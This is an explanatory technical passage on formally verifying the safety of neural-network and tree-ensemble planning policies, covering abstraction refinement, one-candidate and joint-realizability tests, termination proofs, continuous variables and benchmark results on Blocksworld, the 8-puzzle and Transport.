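The abstraction works for any kind of policy, not just neural networks, as long as some solver can answer the queries. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues use it to verify policies made of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests such as "x < 5" and outputs a number. Every label has its own set of trees, and the policy picks the label whose trees give the highest sum.

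Veritas is a solver used for policies that are tree ensembles. It searches for an input that maximizes the difference between the sum of the trees' outputs for one label and the highest such sum for any other label. If the difference can be positive, the policy picks that label for at least one input. Veritas starts with a range for each variable and narrows these ranges until they lead to a single leaf in every tree.

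Veritas accepts only a separate range for each variable, such as 2 ≤ x < 5, but edge queries also contain constraints such as y − x = 3. Jain and colleagues encode these as additional trees that act as penalties. For example, if all sums lie between 0 and 10, the new trees add −10 to the label's sum whenever the values violate the constraint, so that sum can't exceed the other labels' sums. For integer variables, the encoding needs one tree for each combination of values that violates the constraint. The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in the constraint, but most constraints in these tasks have few variables. Auxiliary variables handle disjunctions without similar exponential growth, and further penalties implement the applicability filter.

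Veritas was at least ten times faster than Z3 on every task, and than Gurobi, a mixed-integer solver, on all but the smallest Blocksworld tasks. The trees were usually much easier to verify than the neural networks they had learned to imitate. In several cases, the verifier proved a tree policy safe, sometimes within seconds, but could not finish with the corresponding network in twelve hours. Most tree policies performed about as well as their networks, although good ones were sometimes hard to train in Beluga, a logistics task based on an Airbus application.

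*Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning* (Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ReLUs with logical operations. Each hidden neuron is an "and" or an "or" of true-or-false inputs, such as whether y ≤ 5, and each label's score is a weighted sum of the results. These policies don't need a specialized solver, so the paper uses Z3.

The new networks learned to imitate ordinary ones on 26 tasks. Within 24 hours, the verifier reached a verdict for 5 of the original networks, 12 of the new networks that copied the chosen action, and 16 of those that copied the scores of all actions. In one case, verification time fell from 22,528 seconds to 43. The comparison favours the new networks somewhat, because the researchers trained several versions for each task and selected the one with the best verification result. Most of the verdicts were "unsafe". The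 verifier proved 4 of the networks that copied the scores safe, about as many as of the original networks, and on some tasks the networks that copied the scores reached the goal much less often than the originals.

A verification result for a policy trained to imitate another does not apply to the original. Jain and colleagues took a neural policy that drives a small robot into a wall and trained tree policies to copy it. The verifier proved the tree policies safe because they turn away at the last step. The researchers call this a coincidence of training, since the training had not rewarded the trees for behaving differently. To benefit from the easier queries, a user therefore has to deploy the policy the solver checked.

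## Testing one candidate run instead of all

The refinement loop that Vinzent and colleagues published in 2023 avoids the exact policy query, which uses copies of the network. Ignoring the policy at first, the loop finds one concrete run that fits the path, then checks whether the policy follows that run. Because the run's states are already known, this check only requires evaluating the network on each of them.

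### The test

The test receives the first group A₀ of an abstract unsafe path and the operators o₀, …, oₙ₋₁ along it. It works as follows:

1. Z3 solves the transition query without the intermediate groups, first for short prefixes of the path and finally for the whole path.
2. If a query has no solution, the system's transitions rule the path out, and the verifier refines the abstraction.
3. Otherwise, Z3 returns a concrete run s₀, …, sₙ, which is the candidate. The verifier evaluates the network on s₀, …, sₙ₋₁ and compares each choice with the label of the operator.
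4. If all the labels agree, the candidate is a real unsafe run, and the verifier reports the policy unsafe.
5. If the policy picks a different label in some state, the verifier treats the path as spurious and refines the abstraction at the first such state.

For a four-step path, this takes four ordinary evaluations of the network instead of a solver query with four copies of it.

A "realizable" result from this test is always right, because the verifier has checked the whole run. However, the fifth step can wrongly report that a path is not realizable, because Z3 returns only one run and the policy might follow another from a different start state. Vinzent and Hoffmann acknowledged this limitation in 2022, so the 2023 algorithm labels such a path spurious only for the start state it tried.

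### A missed run in the one-variable example

Suppose again that runs may start at x ≤ 5, so that the run 5, 7, 9 makes the policy unsafe. The loop begins without predicates. If it always finds the shortest abstract unsafe path, and Z3 returns 4 when it could return either 4 or 5, the loop proceeds like this:

| round | groups | abstract unsafe path | result of the test | new predicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
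| 1 | {0, …, 11} | no steps | no start state is unsafe | x ≥ 8 |
| 2 | {0, …, 7}, {8, …, 11} | one go step | no start state reaches x ≥ 8 in one step | x ≥ 6 |
| 3 | {0, …, 5}, {6, 7}, {8, …, 11} | two go steps | the candidate is 4, 6, 8, but the policy stops at 4 | x < 5 |
| 4 | {0, …, 4}, {5}, {6, 7}, {8, …, 11} | two go steps from {5} | the candidate is 5, 7, 9, and the policy picks go at 5 and 7 | none, the policy is unsafe |

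In the third round, the one-candidate test wrongly rejects the path from {0, …, 5} through {6, 7} to {8, …, 11} because it has only tried 4. The run 5, 7, 9 realizes this path, so the exact query would have ended the loop there. But the new predicate puts 4 and 5 in different groups. In the fourth round, 5 is the only start state in the path's first group, so Z3 has to return it.

With the original start condition x ≤ 4, the first three rounds are the same and produce the same predicates. The third path is now actually spurious, because 4 is the only start state from which two go steps reach an unsafe state, and the policy stops at 4. In the fourth round, {5} no longer contains a start state and the policy always stops in {0, …, 4}, so the abstraction proves the policy safe. The verifier can treat both cases alike in the third round because the same refinement leads to the right verdict in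 each.

### Turning a failed run into predicates

When the transitions rule a path out, the new predicates are weakest preconditions, which state what must hold before each step for the failed constraint to hold at the end. The verifier computes them by working backwards from the constraint, replacing each variable with the expression that the update assigns to it. In the second round, this turns x ≥ 8 into x ≥ 6. Two go steps would give the predicates x ≥ 8, x ≥ 6 and x ≥ 4.

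After this refinement, the constraint would hold at the end of those steps either for all states in a group or for none. The calculation does not include the guards along the way, so the same sequence of operators may still appear in the next abstraction. If it does, it must fail at a guard in an earlier step, and the point of failure can only move forward a limited number of times. Vinzent and Hoffmann considered including the guards, which would remove the path in a single round, but in preliminary experiments this added many irrelevant predicates and made the loop much slower.

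When the policy is the cause, the verifier has a state s on the candidate run in which the policy picks the wrong label. It also has a witness w, a state in the same group in which the policy picks the right one. There are two methods for choosing new predicates.

Concretization exclusion separates s from every other state. For each variable v, it adds the predicates v ≤ s(v) − 1 and v ≥ s(v) + 1, where s(v) is the value of v in s. In the third round of the example, it would add x ≤ 3 and x ≥ 5, which leaves 4 in a group of its own.

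Witness splitting only separates s from w. For each variable v whose values differ between the two states, it adds the predicate v < w(v) if s has the smaller value and v > w(v) if s has the larger one. The table uses this method. The witness for the edge from {0, …, 5} to {6, 7} is 5, because this is the only state in the first group where the policy picks go. Since s = 4 is smaller than 5, the new predicate is x < 5.

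Here x < 5 describes the policy's decision boundary exactly, but in general both methods only approximate it. They can also differ greatly in speed. Suppose an operator leads from each of the states 0 to 5 directly to an unsafe state, all six are start states, and the policy takes this operator only at 5. If Z3 returns 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn, exclusion removes one state at a time and needs five refinements before the test tries 5. Splitting needs only one refinement, whichever of the states 0 to 4 Z3 returns first.

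If the policy deviates from the path at a later step, the verifier also has to carry the new constraint back to the start. Suppose a different policy picked go at 4 but stopped at 6, and the witness for the second step was 7. Splitting gives the predicate x < 7 for the state after the first step, and its weakest precondition under go is x < 5. With both predicates, any group that contains 4 contains only states below 5. One go step from there leads only to states below 7, so 7 can no longer be a witness for the second step of the abstract path.

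### Why the loop still reaches a verdict

A missed run cannot lead to a wrong verdict, because the verifier reports "unsafe" only after checking a complete run, and the abstraction still contains any run that the test missed. Vinzent and colleagues proved that the loop always ends, because each refinement separates at least two states that were in the same group.

To see why, suppose the candidate fails in its state sᵢ. Let w₀, …, wᵢ be the witnesses for the edges of the abstract path up to that point. The refinement uses a constraint φ that has different truth values in sᵢ and wᵢ:

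- If a guard fails, φ is the guard, which wᵢ satisfies and sᵢ does not.
- With concretization exclusion, φ excludes only sᵢ. The witness is a different state, since the policy picks the required label there.
- With witness splitting, φ holds in sᵢ and not in wᵢ.

If the unsafe condition fails at the end of the path, φ is that condition, and an unsafe state in the last group replaces wᵢ.

The verifier adds φ and its weakest preconditions φ₀, …, φᵢ₋₁ for the earlier steps. This must separate either s₀ from w₀ or the successor of some witness from the next witness. Otherwise, s₀ and w₀ would still be in the same group and agree on φ₀. A state satisfies φ₀ exactly when its successor satisfies φ₁, so s₁ and the successor of w₀ would agree on φ₁. That successor would be in the same group as w₁, so s₁ and w₁ would also agree on φ₁. Repeating this for each step shows that sᵢ and wᵢ would agree on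 φ, which is a contradiction.

Each refinement therefore adds at least one non-empty group. A system with N states allows at most N − 1 refinements, after which every group would contain a single state and every abstract path would be a real run. The example has twelve states, so the limit is 11, and the loop needed 3. For a task with millions of states, the limit has no practical value except to guarantee that the loop ends.

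The proof does not depend on which candidate Z3 returns. The 2023 algorithm tries only one candidate before each refinement, but the proof would also hold if the verifier tried several. Trying several would make misses rarer but require more Z3 queries.

Only the last step, from "each round separates two states" to "the loop ends", needs the system to be finite. With infinitely many states, the loop could go on separating states forever. Suppose x is a real number, runs start at x ≤ 3, and the policy picks an action that leads directly to an unsafe state whenever x > 3. The policy is safe, and the predicate x ≤ 3 would prove it. Witness splitting can use only the witnesses it receives, so if these are 5, 4, 3.5, 3.25 and so on, it adds x < 5, x < 4, x < 3.5 and x < 3.25 without ever reaching 3. An exact path test would not help, because every path the loop rejects in this example is spurious.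 With integers, the witnesses cannot get closer to the boundary than 4, and x < 4 is enough. The 2023 paper mentions infinite and continuous systems as possible extensions, but its theorem does not cover them.

### Results on the benchmarks

The 2023 experiments covered Blocksworld with four, six and eight blocks, the 8-puzzle, and Transport. Each task except Transport had policies that took the cost of moves into account and policies that ignored it. Each of these nine settings had three networks of different sizes, which gives the 27 combinations of task and network. A Blocksworld state is unsafe if too many blocks are on the table, and an 8-puzzle state is unsafe if the tiles are in certain forbidden positions.

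Witness splitting was the better of the two refinement methods. It reached verdicts on 20 policies and proved 14 of them safe. The 20 included all nine policies with 16 neurons per layer, six of those with 32 and five of those with 64.

Vinzent and colleagues compared the loop with nuXmv, a general model checker without built-in support for neural networks. They encoded each policy as ordinary constraints and tried six of nuXmv's methods. Two were forms of bounded model checking, and two combined predicate abstraction with refinement. The fifth began with some of the variables and added more as needed. The sixth, IC3, proves safety by gradually ruling out states that could lead to an unsafe one. All except plain bounded model checking can prove safety in principle, but none proved any policy safe. IC3 and one of the predicate abstraction methods never reached a verdict, safe or unsafe.

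In 2022, Vinzent and Hoffmann also extended their own bounded model checker to prove safety. The checker stops once every run of a given length repeats a state, because longer runs then don't need to be checked. It never reached such a length on these tasks.

On the six unsafe policies the results were mixed. Running times are in seconds:

| policy | steps in the unsafe run | loop with witness splitting | loop with exclusion | fastest nuXmv method |
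|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-puzzle, ignoring costs, 16 neurons per layer | 2 | 280.5 | 221.5 | 16.5 |
| 8 blocks, with costs, 16 | 2 | 169.2 | 10.0 | 7.8 |
| 8-puzzle, with costs, 16 | 4 | 8,039 | 7,383 | 811 |
| Transport, 16 | 1 | 1.3 | 335.4 | 245.7 |
| Transport, 32 | 1 | 63.7 | 360.7 | 1,500 |
| Transport, 64 | 1 | 1.4 | 608.6 | 15.7 |

In the first three cases, nuXmv was 10 to 22 times as fast as the loop with witness splitting, but on Transport it was 11 to 189 times slower. A user who suspects that a policy is unsafe could reasonably run both.

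In the comparison, the whole tool proved things that nuXmv, a general model checker, could not. The tool also uses Marabou, which nuXmv does not, so the comparison does not show how much of the advantage comes from the one-candidate test. The experiments did not run the loop with the exact path test, so they do not show whether the shortcut saves time overall.

Exclusion decided 17 policies, three fewer than splitting, but it was faster on 11. It did well on small tasks, including five of the six four-block policies, where it soon collected enough predicates to decide the policy. On larger tasks, the many predicates it added hindered it.

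The loop also depends on finding an abstract unsafe path quickly in each round. The tool first explores the groups that look closest to an unsafe one, counting the predicates whose truth values differ from those the unsafe condition requires. Without this heuristic, the loop with witness splitting decided 13 policies instead of 20, and its time on the unsafe eight-block policy rose from 169 seconds to almost eight hours. The heuristic made little difference on Transport, where the unsafe condition is a single flag, so the count cannot guide the search.

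### What missed runs may cost

If the verifier misses a run, it needs at least one more round of refining the abstraction and searching it. The published figures do not separate missed runs from paths that were really spurious because of the policy, so how often this happened is unknown.

The best indication comes from the Transport policy with 32 neurons per layer. Its unsafe run has only one step, yet the candidate failed because of the policy in 20 of the 22 rounds. Vinzent and colleagues presume, but did not test, that the loop kept looking for the right start state for the final path. If so, most of these rounds were misses. For the other two Transport policies, the candidate failed because of the policy in only 3 and 2 rounds.

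An exact query for a one-step path needs only one copy of the network, like the edge queries the tool already sends to Marabou. A single exact query might therefore have replaced many of the rounds in this case. For longer paths, the exact query would be harder and the shortcut more attractive.

The number of rounds is also an unreliable measure of how long verification takes. On the same policy, exclusion needed only 8 rounds, 7 of them because of the policy, but took almost six times as long as splitting, which finished 22 rounds in about a minute. When Vinzent and Hoffmann verified this policy again in 2024 with a later version of the tool, under the same definition of safety and the same limits, it took half a second. They do not explain the difference or report the number of rounds. Some other policies took longer than before, including a six-block policy with 32 neurons per layer that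 takes costs into account, for which the time increased from about 22 minutes to almost seven hours.

### Choosing predicates by their relevance to the policy

Witness splitting adds a predicate for every variable whose value differs between the failed state and the witness, even if the policy's decision does not depend on that variable. Suppose the policy's decision depends only on x, and it picks go at x = 5 and y = 2 but stops at x = 4 and y = 9. Splitting adds both x < 5 and y > 2, but the second predicate does not help describe the decision boundary.

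In another 2023 paper, Vinzent and colleagues tried to leave such variables out. The loop is still guaranteed to end as long as each split uses at least one variable in which the two states differ. Their method is based on VeriX, a technique for finding which parts of an input, such as the pixels of an image, explain a network's decision. It starts from the witness and tests one variable at a time. Marabou checks whether the policy's chosen label could change if this variable and those already found irrelevant moved part of the way towards their values in the failed state. If the label can't change, the variable is irrelevant. In the example, y can move all the way from 2 to 9 without changing the label, so only x < 5 remains.

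The result depends on how far the variables may move and on the order in which the method considers them. A binary search finds the smallest distance, as a fraction of the way to the failed state, at which at least one variable becomes relevant. The method considers the least influential variables first, so that as many as possible are found irrelevant. To estimate a variable's influence, it sets the variable to its lowest and highest values and compares the network's outputs.

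The researchers also varied the position of the split. A split at the witness can be far from the decision boundary, and approaching the boundary may then take many rounds. For example, suppose the policy picks a label when x ≥ 3, the failed state is x = 0, and the witness is x = 11. The predicate x < 11 then separates only the last value from the others. The researchers tried two alternatives, splitting halfway between the two states and using the distance from the binary search to estimate where the boundary lies.

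Vinzent and colleagues compared seven combinations of methods for choosing variables and split points, one of which chose both at random. They ran each combination ten times, with different random seeds, on 18 policies for Blocksworld and the 8-puzzle. Of the 16 policies that at least one combination decided, the new selection method had the best average time on 7. Using all variables was best on 5, using only the most influential variable on 3, and random choice on 1. On 9 policies, all seven combinations had average times of the same order of magnitude. Vinzent and colleagues call the results highly inconclusive.

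The method added fewer predicates per refinement, but the loop then needed more refinements. For the smallest six-block policy that ignored costs, the predicates added because of the policy fell from 18 to 10 on average. The number of rounds rose from 21 to 30, and the total number of predicates stayed at 38 because refinements caused by the system's transitions added enough predicates to offset the drop. Splitting at the witness was usually better than splitting halfway, with lower average times on 11 policies when the tool used all variables.

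The times also varied widely between seeds. For each of the seven combinations, the standard deviation was the same order of magnitude as the average on at least half of the 16 policies. The researchers suspect this is because the refinement depends on which states Z3 and Marabou happen to return. They also suspect that the benchmarks are too small for a careful choice of predicates to matter, since random choices did almost as well on many of them.

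## Testing one subset of paths instead of all

The verifier collects paths for a counterexample until it has a set U whose realizable probability R(U) exceeds the limit p, but R(U) does not account for the policy. To determine exactly whether the probability still exceeds p under the policy, the verifier might have to test a huge number of subsets. The 2026 method of Vinzent and colleagues tests only one, much as their 2023 method tries only one candidate run for a single path.

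### The test

The policy half of the analysis works as follows:

1. The verifier takes the subset U* that has the greatest realizable probability without the policy. The MaxSMT solver has already found it. It consists of the paths that the best start state allows, and their probabilities add up to R(U).
2. For each path in U*, the verifier checks whether the policy follows it from some start state. If the policy does not follow one of them from any start state, the verifier refines the abstraction as it would for a single spurious path, and the analysis ends.
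3. If every path passes, the verifier checks whether U* is jointly realizable, meaning that the policy follows all its paths from one common start state.
4. If it is, the verifier reports the policy unsafe.
5. If it is not, the verifier adds predicates that separate the paths' start states, and the next round begins.

The second step is not strictly necessary, because a set that contains a spurious path cannot be jointly realizable. But queries for single paths are smaller, and a failed one identifies the path to address.

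A "yes" in the third step proves the policy unsafe. All the paths belong to the same abstract counterexample, so the verifier can add their probabilities. The sum, R(U), is greater than p, so the policy exceeds the limit from the common start state. Any other unsafe paths from that state can only increase the probability.

A "no" answer rules out only U*. The verifier chose this subset without considering the policy, and the policy may follow every path in another subset whose total probability is lower but still above p.

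That other subset must contain at least one path that is not in U*. The verifier adds paths to U in order of decreasing probability and checks U against the policy as soon as R(U) exceeds p. R(U) can therefore exceed p by at most the probability of the last path added. Every path in U* is at least as probable as that one, so removing any path brings the total down to p or less.

The missing paths may even lie outside U. Before the verifier rejects a counterexample because of the system's transitions, it normally checks that the unused probability ε could not make up the difference. It makes no such check when it tests the counterexample against the policy, and refines after a single negative result, even if improbable paths outside U would bring some start state above the limit.

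### The example with three paths

In the example with paths A, B and C and a limit of 0.4, the collection ended with all three paths in U and R(U) = 0.42. This total comes from start state 0, which allows A and C when the policy is ignored, so U* is {A, C}.

Each path passes the test alone, but the policy follows A only from start state 0 and C only from start state 1, so the joint check fails. The policy is still unsafe, because it follows B and C from start state 1, with a total probability of 0.41. The check misses this because the verifier ranks {B, C} just below {A, C} when it ignores the policy.

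The verifier now adds the predicate x ≤ 0, which puts the two start states in different groups. The loop continues like this:

| round | start groups | highest abstract probability | U* | joint check | result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1} | 0.63 | A, C | fails | new predicate x ≤ 0 |
| 2 | {0} and {1} | 0.41, from {1} | B, C | succeeds from start state 1 | the policy is unsafe |

In the second round, A is the only unsafe path from the group {0}, with probability 0.22. The counterexample therefore starts in {1}, where A no longer competes with B. The verifier collects B and then C, and the joint check succeeds.

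If p is 0.415, the first round is the same, but the "no" is now correct for the whole set, and the same predicate leads to a proof of safety. As in the single-path test, the verifier does not need to determine whether its "no" was a miss.

### Start witness splitting

The predicate x ≤ 0 came from a method that Vinzent and colleagues call start witness splitting. The method begins with a finite set S₀ of start states from the counterexample's start group. For each variable v, the verifier adds the predicate v ≤ c for every value c that v takes in S₀, except the largest. If S₀ contains the states (2, 7), (5, 7) and (9, 1) for the variables x and y, the new predicates are x ≤ 2, x ≤ 5 and y ≤ 1. Any two different states in S₀ differ in some variable, and the predicate for the smaller value separates them.

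The choice of S₀ depends on why the set failed:

- If the policy is the cause, S₀ contains one start state for each path in U*, from which the policy follows that path. In the example these are 0 for A and 1 for C.
- If the transitions are the cause, S₀ contains the best start state, which allows all of U*, and one start state for each path in U that it does not allow. In the example with p = 0.5, these are 0 for A and C, and 1 for B.

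Hermanns and colleagues derive predicates from formulas that describe all the start states of each path. For a neural network policy, such a formula would have to include the network. Start witness splitting uses only individual states that the solver has already found, so its predicates remain simple.

However, these predicates only approximate the boundary between the paths' start states. Suppose x is an integer from 0 to 9, and the policy follows one path when x starts between 0 and 3 and another when it starts between 4 and 9. If the solver returns 3 for the first path, the predicate x ≤ 3 separates the two regions in one refinement. If it returns 0, the predicate x ≤ 0 separates only that value from the rest. In the worst case, the solver returns 0, 1, 2 and 3 in turn, and the loop needs four refinements.

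The number of predicates can also grow quickly. If S₀ contains 100 states that all have different values in each of five variables, a single refinement adds 495 predicates. These divide the state space into as many as 10 billion groups, although the verifier builds only those it needs.

### The cut-off on improbable paths

A counterexample can also escape the verifier earlier, while it is still collecting paths. Let p_ε be the minimum path probability, which the user sets in advance. The verifier may add another path to U as long as

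the probabilities in U add up to at most p, or every path in U has a probability of at least p_ε.

If neither holds and R(U) is still not above p, the verifier refines the abstraction.

Without a cut-off, the verifier might collect paths forever, even if no path is spurious. Suppose the limit p is 0.4, start state 0 allows infinitely many paths with a total probability of exactly 0.4, and start state 1 allows infinitely many others with a total of 0.2. No finite set of paths has a realizable probability above 0.4, so the verifier can never confirm the counterexample. It can never reject it either, because ε always includes some unused paths from start state 1, which keep R(U) + ε above 0.4. The cut-off ends the search, and the refinement separates the two start states. The highest abstract probability is then 0.4, which does not exceed p, so the policy is safe.

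The cut-off can also cause a miss. Suppose the policy follows these paths, with p = 0.4 and p_ε = 10⁻⁵:

| start state | unsafe paths | total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | one with probability 0.3 and 40,000 with probability 0.000005 each | 0.5 |
| 1 | one with probability 0.25 | 0.25 |

The verifier first collects the two probable paths, whose probabilities add up to 0.55. No start state allows both, so R(U) is 0.3. The verifier then adds one of the improbable paths, which triggers the cut-off with R(U) at 0.300005. It refines the abstraction, even though the policy is unsafe from start state 0.

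The new predicate puts the two start states in different groups. In the next round, the path with probability 0.25 no longer contributes to the sum for start state 0. The sum exceeds 0.4, and the cut-off applies, only after the verifier has collected the path with probability 0.3 and 20,001 improbable ones. All these paths share a start state, so the joint check succeeds. The cut-off therefore does not limit the size of U in general, because the verifier always collects enough paths to exceed p in the abstraction.

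### Four guarantees

Vinzent and colleagues prove four theorems about the method:

1. The analysis of each counterexample ends.
2. If the analysis finds a counterexample real, the policy is unsafe.
3. The whole loop ends.
4. The final verdict is correct, whether it is "safe" or "unsafe".

The analysis ends because both conditions for adding another path must eventually fail. Han and colleagues proved that finitely many paths are enough for the sum to exceed p. The probabilities of all paths in the counterexample add up to at most 1, so at most 100,000 paths can have a probability of 10⁻⁵ or more, and any path after these falls below the cut-off. The policy half then runs a finite number of tests.

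The analysis classifies a counterexample as real only after the joint check returns "yes", so the second theorem follows from the argument for that case.

The whole loop ends if every round without a verdict separates two concrete states that were in the same group. Vinzent and colleagues proved in 2023 that this holds for single spurious paths. For sets of paths, start witness splitting separates all the states in S₀, which come from the same start group. The remaining question is whether S₀ always contains at least two different states.

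It does when the policy is the cause, because the joint check would have succeeded if the policy had followed every path in U* from the same state in S₀.

When the transitions are the cause, S₀ contains a second state if some path in U lies outside U*, because the best start state does not allow that path. Suppose there were no such path. Then R(U) would equal the sum of all probabilities in U, which leads to a contradiction in both cases:

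- If the verifier had rejected the counterexample because R(U) + ε ≤ p, the total abstract probability would be at most p, and there would have been no counterexample to analyze.
- If the verifier had stopped because of the cut-off, the sum would exceed p. R(U) would then exceed p too, and the verifier would have continued with the policy instead of refining.

The second case depends on whether the cut-off allows the sum to equal p. In a 2025 workshop version of the paper, Vinzent and colleagues let the collection stop when the sum was equal to p. If one start state allowed all the collected paths, R(U) would also equal p, S₀ would contain only that state, and the refinement would not separate anything. The 2026 condition excludes this rare case by requiring the sum to be greater than p.

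Every refinement therefore separates at least two states, and the loop ends for the same reason as the 2023 one.

The fourth theorem combines two earlier results. The loop reports "unsafe" only for a counterexample that the analysis found to be real, and "safe" only if the highest abstract probability is at most p. A "safe" result is still a proof after a miss, because a failed check only adds predicates and never removes anything the policy can do. Like the other guarantees, this theorem assumes that the solvers return correct results.

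### What a miss costs

As with single paths, testing a subset that the policy does not follow requires at least one more round. One more was enough in the example with A, B and C. In general, the next counterexample may lead to another such subset, and the abstraction grows with each refinement.

If the verifier runs out of time or memory after a series of misses, it leaves an unsafe policy undecided, even though an exact test might have shown that the policy is unsafe. The highest abstract probability from the last completed search is still a valid upper bound on the policy's unsafety probability.

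The shortcut avoids searching through many subsets, but its single query can still be very large because it needs copies of the network for all the paths in U*. Whether the shortcut saves time overall therefore depends on how often it misses and how large the sets are. The 2026 paper does not report how many joint checks failed or how many of those failures were misses.

### Continuous variables

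All four theorems assume that every variable is an integer from a bounded interval. This is a serious restriction for robots and other physical systems. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) calls the assumption that a discrete abstraction can faithfully model the environment "burdensome and unrealistic in most cases". Vinzent and colleagues name continuous variables as an important direction for future work on the probabilistic method.

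Most of the reasoning does not depend on the number of states. Finitely many predicates produce finitely many groups, even if each group contains infinitely many states. The abstraction still includes everything the policy can do, so a "safe" verdict remains correct. An "unsafe" verdict also remains correct because it is based on a particular start state. The analysis of each counterexample still ends, because the proof that it ends uses only the paths and their probabilities.

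As with single paths, only the guarantee that the loop ends relies on a finite number of states. A change to the three-path example shows how the loop can then keep missing the same set. Let x be any real number from 0 to 1, and let push apply at y = 1 if x ≤ 0.25, at y = 2 if x > 0.25, and always at y = 3. The network stays the same, and the policy picks stop in a tie. The paths then have these start states:

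| path | probability | start states without the policy | start states under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.22 | x ≤ 0.25 | x ≤ 0.25 |
| B | 0.21 | x > 0.25 | x > 0.25 |
| C | 0.20 | all | x > 0.25 |

With p = 0.4, the policy is unsafe from every start state above 0.25, because it follows both B and C from those states. But the verifier again tests {A, C} first, and the joint check fails. If the solver returns x = 0 as the start state for A, the new predicate is x ≤ 0. The group of all larger values still contains start states for all three paths, so the next round repeats the same test. The solver may then return 0.125, 0.1875, 0.21875 and so on, halving the distance to 0.25 each time. The loop adds a predicate in every round but never separates the two regions or finds {B, C}.

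Later rounds are certain to correct a miss when there are finitely many states, but in this example they may never do so, even though {B, C} is realizable from three quarters of the range of start states. The verifier still cannot wrongly report that the policy is safe, because the highest abstract probability remains 0.63.

An exact test of the set would find {B, C} in the first round. But with p = 0.415, the policy is safe, and the same endless series of predicates can occur even with exact tests.

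Such loops can still succeed on infinite systems. Jain and colleagues applied the method for systems without random outcomes to a small robot with real-valued distance sensors. They checked whether the robot would ever drive into an obstacle a given number of steps away. For a safe neural policy, the verification time stayed constant as this distance grew, because the verifier always found the same small reason for safety. Their model allows more sensor readings than the real, non-linear sensors can produce, so a "safe" verdict also holds for the modeled environment, but an unsafe run may exist only in the model.

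Hermanns and colleagues also verified infinite systems with random outcomes, though without a policy. One was a protocol with unbounded sequence numbers for sending data over an unreliable connection. The loop needed three rounds, 40 predicates and 87 seconds to check a limit on how many more packages could be sent than received. They do not state a theorem that the loop always ends.

A tool for continuous systems therefore needs a stopping rule for the whole loop as well as for each analysis. When an abstract path is spurious, *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) splits a group on the path into the states that a run can reach and those it cannot, and continues until it rules out the path or meets a stopping condition. The abstraction covers all of the system's behaviour after every split, so stopping early cannot produce a false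 proof, though it can leave the question open.

### Reading "not confirmed" as "safe"

The guarantees hold only if the verifier refines the abstraction after a failed check. Suppose a tool stopped after the first failed joint check and reported the policy safe. In the original three-path example with p = 0.4, this verdict would be wrong, because the policy reaches an unsafe state with probability 0.41 from start state 1.

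Exact tests would not justify this shortcut either, because showing that one counterexample is spurious does not rule out others. When runs in the one-variable example may start at 5, the loop correctly rejects its first two abstract paths, one with no steps and one with a single step, but the run 5, 7, 9 still makes the policy unsafe.

The same error can be harder to notice if a tool deletes the rejected paths from the abstraction and recomputes the probability. In the three-path example, deleting A and C lowers the total from 0.63 to 0.21, well below the limit of 0.4. But the policy does follow A from start state 0 and C from start state 1, so the tool would have deleted real behaviour, and the abstraction could no longer prove anything about the policy.

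A tool may delete part of an abstraction if a separate argument shows that the deletion is harmless. *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems* gives the example of an edge from a group back to itself, which can block a proof that something eventually happens. The verifier may remove this edge if it can show that every run leaves the group within a fixed number of steps. One of the two techniques in the guide tests a sample of runs, which gives only a statistical guarantee. Any proof that relies on a deletion justified this way is also statistical.

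A tool that reaches its time limit has to report a third result, "undecided", and can add the highest abstract probability it has computed. If that probability is 0.63 and the maximum allowed is 0.4, the policy may be safe or unsafe.

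## What the probabilistic experiments show

Vinzent and colleagues tested their 2026 method on versions of Blocksworld, the 8-puzzle and Transport in which chance can lead to an unsafe state:

- In Blocksworld, blocks sometimes drop onto the table, which can leave too many there.
- In the 8-puzzle, a tile sometimes moves to a forbidden position.
- In Transport, the truck may drop a package when it loads more than one, and dropping a package is unsafe.

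As in the earlier experiments, the networks have 16, 32 or 64 neurons per layer, only some policies account for move costs, and each run was limited to twelve hours and 4 GB of memory. Thirteen of the 32 instances use an applicability filter. In the main experiments, the loop searched for the policy's unsafety probability, with no limit p fixed in advance.

### How the loop narrows an interval

The loop looks for the policy's maximum unsafety probability, which is the probability from the worst start state with the worst adversary. The policy may be much safer from other start states. The highest abstract probability is an upper bound on this maximum, and the total probability of any set of paths that passes the joint check is a lower bound. The incremental version of the loop starts with the interval [0, 1] and p = 0:

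1. Build the abstraction and compute its highest unsafety probability. If this is below the current upper bound, use it as the new upper bound.
2. If the upper bound is at most p, reduce p in steps of 0.05 until it is below the upper bound.
3. Analyze the counterexample with the current p. If the joint check succeeds, raise the lower bound to the total probability of the confirmed paths. Then raise p in steps of 0.05 until it is at least as high as the lower bound, and continue with the paths already collected.
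4. If the analysis does not confirm the counterexample, add predicates and go back to step 1.

The loop ends as soon as the two bounds are at most 0.05 apart.

In the example with paths A, B and C, suppose the predicates already distinguish all values of y, while p and the lower bound are still 0. The loop then continues like this:

| event | p | lower bound | upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| the abstraction allows A, B and C together | 0 | 0 | 0.63 |
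| the joint check confirms A alone | 0 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| the joint check rejects A and C, and the loop adds x ≤ 0 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
| the new abstraction separates the two start states | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.41 |
| the joint check confirms B and C | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

By the third row, the verifier has collected all three paths, and the policy follows B and C from start state 1. An exact test would therefore raise the lower bound to 0.41 immediately, but the joint check tries only A and C, so the bound stays at 0.22 for another round. If the verifier ran out of time at this point, it would report [0.22, 0.63], which is correct but much wider than the [0.41, 0.63] it would report with an exact test.

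### Narrow and uninformative intervals

The loop finished on 16 of the 32 instances. The table shows a selection of finished and unfinished runs:

| policy | filter | interval | time in seconds | share of time spent on counterexamples | largest path set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 neurons per layer | no | [0.37, 0.41] | 18 | 1% | tens |
| 4 blocks, ignoring costs, 16 | yes | [0.41, 0.65] | not finished | 100% | tens of thousands |
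| 4 blocks, with costs, 32 | no | [0.27, 0.28] | 1,145 | 34% | thousands |
| 6 blocks, ignoring costs, 32 | no | [0.27, 0.30] | 14,227 | 0% | hundreds |
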